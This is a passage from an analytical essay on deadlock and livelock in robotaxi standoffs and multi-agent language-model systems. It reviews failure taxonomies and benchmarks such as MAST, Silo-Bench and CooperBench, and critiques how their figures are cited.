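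In the best-known video, from 6 December 2025, two Waymos are touching on a San Francisco street while a third waits to get past. Waymo told Zhou that the two empty cars had made minor contact during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, and that staff had driven them away manually. This wasn't a deadlock in the strict sense, because the cars had stopped after a collision and needed help from people. It is unclear how long they blocked the street (Hoodline, 2025).

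The cause of a standstill is sometimes unknown. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two Waymos that stayed at a traffic light for 50 minutes, until the driver behind them called the police. Nothing in the article suggests the cars were waiting for each other.

### Honking cars and real standoffs

From 28 July 2024, residents near a Waymo car park in San Francisco heard the company's cars honking at one another at all hours. Kothari (2024) explains in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* that the cars honked when something came too close. Futurism's *Incessant Honking* describes cars trying to get past others pulling into and out of spaces, and all of them slowing to a crawl. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* says that the honking continued after at least two software updates.

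This was congestion rather than deadlock, because the cars were still moving. It resembled livelock in that each car kept reacting to the others, and honking was useless because the other cars had no drivers to hear it. But no car was reported to have failed to park or leave, so it wasn't livelock either.

Three other incidents come closer to a true standoff. Zhou describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymos were behind a delivery van while a third, coming the other way, had stopped as it tried to pass the van, with a fourth behind it. If each side needed space the other occupied, they were waiting for each other, as in the corridor. Any deadlock would have lasted only until the van drove off.

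In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked vehicles on both sides. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown caught on video. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The Waymo and the Zoox met face to face, and the Cybercab was caught in the standoff. According to the person who filmed them, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed and came back.

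The street was one lane wide, so the cars facing each other seem to have been deadlocked for as long as neither reversed. The Cybercab's movements looked more like livelock, since it kept moving without making progress. But this interpretation is based on one video and its description, which don't establish how the standoff ended or whether remote staff stepped in.

A few days later, also in Austin, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind. The account in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) is based on a passenger's posts. The Cybercab could leave if either Waymo made room, so a cycle with just one of them wouldn't trap it. But the Waymo behind was waiting for the Cybercab to move. If the Waymo in front was also waiting for the Cybercab, all three were in a knot.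 The simplest way out was for the Waymo in front to reverse, and the passenger didn't explain why it hadn't.

In both Austin cases, the cars belonged to different companies. Ifeng reports that such cars cannot communicate with each other or negotiate who goes first. A central planner like those in warehouses would require the companies to share their routes. A fixed rule would require less of them. For example, the car closer to a place where it can pull over could be required to reverse. Each car could often see which one is closer, but the rule would help only if every company's cars used it and agreed about the distances.

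## How much reported failure is deadlock or livelock

Many of the robotaxi "standoffs" turned out to be queues or collisions. Reports of failure among language-model agents also need to be checked for actual deadlock or livelock, because a team of agents can fail in many ways without getting stuck. Several studies have counted failures in such teams, and other writers cite the figures as evidence that agents block or interfere with one another.

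### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a widely quoted list of failure types built from records of agents working on benchmark tasks. Some of the systems imitate a software company, with agents as programmers and testers, while others solve maths problems or use everyday apps.

The researchers started without fixed categories. They read more than 150 records from five systems, noted every kind of failure they saw and grouped their notes into a draft list. Three of them then used the list to label the same five records separately. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After several rounds of rewriting the definitions, it reached 0.88. To label more records, they had OpenAI's o1 model apply the same definitions, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

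The April 2025 version, based on just over 200 records, gives these figures:

| Group | Failure type | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task | 10.98% |
| Specification | Disobeying the assigned role | 0.50% |
| Specification | Repeating steps | 17.14% |
| Specification | Losing the conversation history | 3.33% |
| Specification | Not recognising when to stop | 9.82% |
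| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.33% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification | 11.65% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting off the task | 7.15% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 1.66% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.98% |
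| Verification | Stopping too early | 7.82% |
| Verification | Checking too little or not at all | 6.82% |
| Verification | Checking wrongly | 6.66% |

None of the 14 types is an agent waiting for another agent. Two of them resemble livelock: repeating steps, which makes up 15.7% of the labels, and not recognising when to stop, which makes up 12.4%. These figures are from the final version, from October 2025, which covers 1,642 records.

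One run can have several labels, and the percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the labels rather than of runs. Suppose ten runs have 40 labels, and six of those are for repeated steps. Repetition is then 15% of the labels, but it may have affected six of the ten runs. The published shares don't show how many runs had a given problem.

Agents that repeat steps aren't necessarily stuck. Cemri and colleagues found repeated steps in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that investigate faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agents repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

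The kinds of failure reported also depend on the type of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that serve different people and keep their information private. Its list has no counterpart to MAST's step repetition, which the paper attributes to agents sharing a single process.

The share of failed runs that hit a round limit is a better clue to how often agents loop, because a run that would otherwise loop forever has to hit the limit. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failed runs of three systems by type. Running out of rounds accounted for 17.24% of failures in AutoGen-Code, 5.26% in RCLAgent and none in SWE-Agent. These are rough upper bounds on endless looping, since slow runs can also hit the limit. The samples were probably small, as the percentages would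 fit 5 failures out of 29, 1 out of 19 and 0 out of 39.

### Why 37% is not a deadlock rate

The misalignment group made up 36.94% of the labels in April 2025 and 32.35% in October. Yang and colleagues, in their position paper, list the earlier figure among failures they attribute to concurrency (several agents acting at the same time) and give its root cause as "stale reads, inconsistent state".

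Most of the group doesn't fit that description. The largest type is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which needs no second agent. The next largest is an agent carrying on when it should have asked a question. These two types make up about 70% of the group, and neither involves a cycle of waiting.

The figures have also changed meaning as people have repeated them. Hayes, writing for the website Forkast, calls the records "production failure traces", but they come from researchers running benchmark tasks. Hayes also combines figures from two versions. The 79% of failures he attributes to specification and coordination matches the first two groups in the April version, but the 15.7% for step repetition comes from the October version.

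### Agents that answer too early

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a group part of the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number in a long list. The agents had to exchange information until every agent could submit the correct answer. The 1,620 runs used groups of 2 to 100 agents and three open-weight models. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 36.9% of its runs.

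The agents acted in rounds. An agent that chose to wait got another turn in the next round even if no one had written to it, so the software could never leave it blocked, but agents could still keep choosing to wait for one another. After 100 rounds, the benchmark counted any missing answer as wrong, without recording whether the agent had been waiting, looping or slow.

Liu and colleagues classified the failures in about 300 runs, roughly half of which had succeeded. A run could have more than one label:

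| Failure | Runs | Share of classified runs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answered before it had enough information | 112 | 37.2% |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 | 29.9% |
| An agent had all the information but miscalculated | 86 | 28.6% |

The most common problem was therefore that agents didn't wait long enough. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of them. An agent takes no further part once it submits, so if it submits early, others that still need its data can get stuck, even with no cycle of agents waiting on each other.

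Few runs can have lasted until the 100-round limit. Failed runs took 12.7 rounds on average, compared with 8.3 for successful ones. If the average for failed runs includes those that never finished, at most 12% of failed runs can have reached round 100, because a larger share would push the average above 12.7 even if all the others ended after one round. Any lasting deadlock or livelock must be among the runs that reached the limit.

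Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, set a similar problem, in which each agent sees one segment of a list and the group has to sort the whole list. Success dropped sharply as groups grew. The researchers trace this to persistent failures in sharing information, agreeing on conventions and ending the task consistently. The trouble with ending could be that some agents stop too soon, that others never stop, or both. The researchers improved results by having agents exchange basic facts about the data early and commit to an answer only once, after checking it.

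### Code that doesn't fit together

In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the problem was usually with the agents' combined work. The benchmark has 652 tasks in which two coding agents add different features to the same project. The features are compatible but affect overlapping or related code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other. Software then merges the copies and runs the tests for both features.

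Success was 30% lower on average when two agents shared the work than when one agent did all of it. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent.

The agents couldn't deadlock over files, because neither could lock the other's copy. Sending a message didn't block the sender either. In one failed run, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. Both agents carried on with assumptions that might not match. If the software had made the first agent wait for a reply, it could have been stuck.

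Agents could take up to 100 actions, and the researchers saw no improvement when they raised the limit. This suggests few agents failed just because they were slow. It doesn't rule out livelock, since extra actions wouldn't help livelocked agents.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it hadn't.
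- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise that the other couldn't check.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed.

Up to 20% of the agents' actions were messages. These reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose incompatible values for the same setting.

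In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop may occur simply because more agents have to succeed. If each agent has its own feature and succeeds independently 83% of the time, two will both succeed in 69% of tasks, but four will all succeed in only 47%. The observed 30% is lower than that, so the larger groups probably also had extra trouble coordinating.

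A drop in success alone is not evidence of deadlock, and some teams of agents do better than a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams outperformed single agents by 57% to 80.8% on financial tasks but did 2% to 15% worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

The failures in the four main studies can be sorted like this:

| Study | Waiting | Looping | Stopping too early | Wrong joint result |
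|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, April 2025 | No category | At most part of two categories, 27% of labels | 7.8% of labels | Not separated from other errors |
| Silo-Bench | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | 37.2% of runs | Different answers in 29.9% of runs |
| CooperBench | Not counted separately | Repeated messages were 14.7% of symptoms, but these need not be loops | Not counted separately | The main measure of failure |
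| Sorting benchmark | Possible where agents don't end together | Possible where agents don't end together | Possible where agents don't end together | The list is out of order |

### The case for concurrency control

Yang and colleagues argue that designers of multi-agent systems should give priority to concurrency control, meaning methods such as locks, separate copies and checks before saving. Their argument has six main premises:

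1. Many agents read and change things that others are also using.
2. Models take far longer to reason than their tools take to act, so there is more time for something to change between an agent's reading it and acting on it.
3. Many failures that people blame on poor coordination match errors known from databases.
4. Such errors make up a large share of reported failures.
5. Systems that control concurrency get better results.
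6. Neither better models nor existing database methods will solve the problem alone.

The first premise holds for a shared code repository, and the paper limits its claim to such systems. The canary case supports the second premise, because the bad image spread while one agent was still working from what it had read.

The third premise is sound for the paper's own examples, but these are failures of safety rather than liveness, because the agents keep going and produce a wrong result. An agent relies on a file that has since changed, one change overwrites another, an agent starts on a plan before a correction arrives, or a message describes a game world that no longer exists. The paper mentions deadlock only as a risk of using locks.

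An agent may follow an old plan because the correction arrived late or because it ignored the correction. Faster delivery would help only in the first case, and the most common cause in CooperBench resembles the second. Concurrency control could still catch some of those errors by rejecting conflicting saves, which would force the agent to look at the conflict. But a check that tested only whether edits overlap would miss two settings with incompatible values.

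The evidence for the fourth premise is weak. Besides citing MAST's 36.9%, the paper attributes "67.1% of failures" in Silo-Bench to concurrency. This figure is the share of runs in which agents answered too early plus the share in which they submitted different answers. Both are shares of all classified runs, including successful ones, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. In total, 135 runs, or 45%, had at least one of the problems. These could still be about nine in ten of the failed runs, so the bigger question is whether concurrency caused them.

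In Silo-Bench, each agent's data stayed the same throughout the run, so no agent could be working from data that had since changed. Different answers often had a simpler explanation. In one run, 97 of 100 agents agreed on a count and two gave other numbers, which could be due to an arithmetic slip. Requiring every agent to report before any could answer would prevent many early answers, but one agent that never reported would then hold up all the others.

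For the fifth premise, the paper cites several systems. CAID's coding agents scored 63.3% with separate copies of the project and 55.5% in a shared workspace, while a single agent scored 57.2%. This is good evidence for keeping agents apart. CodeR solved 22% of its problems with a graph of task dependencies and 10% without it, but the graph may also have helped agents understand the work, so its effect on timing is unclear. MegaAgent finished in 800 seconds with agents working in parallel and 4,505 seconds without, which shows that parallel work can save time but not that it prevents errors.

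To support the sixth premise, the paper argues that conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. This is true only if the agents keep using the same resources. In Anthropic's game experiments, agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by staying out of one another's files.

The recommendation may therefore be right even though the paper doesn't establish how often concurrency causes failures. It also gives no reason to think deadlock is common now. Adding locks would make deadlock more likely, as the two-phase locking runs in CoAgent's tests showed.

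The position paper, Silo-Bench and the sorting benchmark are the three sources most directly about this problem. They are not fully independent, because Xin Yang and Wenyuan Jiang worked on all three.

### Reports from real use

Incident reports and framework issue trackers can prove that a failure happens, but they rarely show how often. Few people report a run in which nothing went wrong, and a single fault in a popular framework can produce hundreds of complaints. Someone whose agents are deadlocked may also see only a timeout and blame the network. The same limits apply to public experiments such as AI Village, where people can watch groups of agents work, unless someone also counts the uneventful runs.

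The developers' accounts in earlier sections have these limits too. Lin, for example, didn't count the agents that forgot to release locks. Hou and colleagues do have a denominator, but it is the number of projects they scanned, so their results can't show how many runs got stuck.

A widely repeated story attributes a $47,000 bill to looping agents. An invoice could confirm the amount but not the cause, because agents can also run up a large bill by doing slow, useful work or by calling an expensive model too often. Checking for livelock would require timestamped records of the agents' messages and tool calls, and a record of whether the task advanced. Even a confirmed case would not show how often livelock occurs.

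### What a usable rate would require

Measuring the rate of deadlock or livelock requires definitions that different people would apply in the same way. For deadlock, one could count any group whose wait-for graph shows that no member can proceed without outside help. A definition of livelock needs a measure of progress and a time limit, such as "no new test passed in two hours, although the agents kept making changes". Some of those agents might have recovered later, so "suspected livelock" would be a more accurate label.

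The reported rate of deadlock can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Suppose ten agents work together for two hours in each of 200 runs, and 50 runs fail, four of them because of deadlock. Deadlock then occurs in 2% of runs, accounts for 8% of failures, and happens once per 1,000 hours of agent work. Only the last figure accounts for group size and run length.

The count also depends on how often agents compete for resources. DPBench's deadlock rates of 25% to 90% come from a game in which every agent needs forks that its neighbours also need. A fair comparison between systems would report how many resources the agents shared, how long they held them, and whether the researchers set up the conflicts on purpose.

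Finally, the logs have to record waits. Most benchmarks record only whether the answer was right, so a deadlocked run that times out looks like any other wrong answer. Yang and colleagues similarly complain that an overall success rate can't separate failures of ability from failures of concurrency. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, describes the effect of parallel execution on agents that act independently as "poorly understood".

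Rare failures need many runs. It takes about 300 runs without a deadlock to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are now old. The failure rates that Cemri and colleagues published in April 2025 come from GPT-4o and Claude 3, and the strongest models in CooperBench were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models often cooperate better. In O'Connor's message games, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.4.

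The improvement isn't uniform, though. GPT-5.4 still deadlocked often in the later dining philosophers experiment, and teams of Opus 5 agents still did worse than a single Opus 5 agent at dividing a computing budget. Neither experiment measured how often such failures occur in ordinary work.

Better models could also make deadlock a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail, two of them because of deadlock. If a new model fails in only 10 of 100 runs, and two of those failures are still deadlocks, deadlock rises from 4% to 20% of failures without becoming more common.
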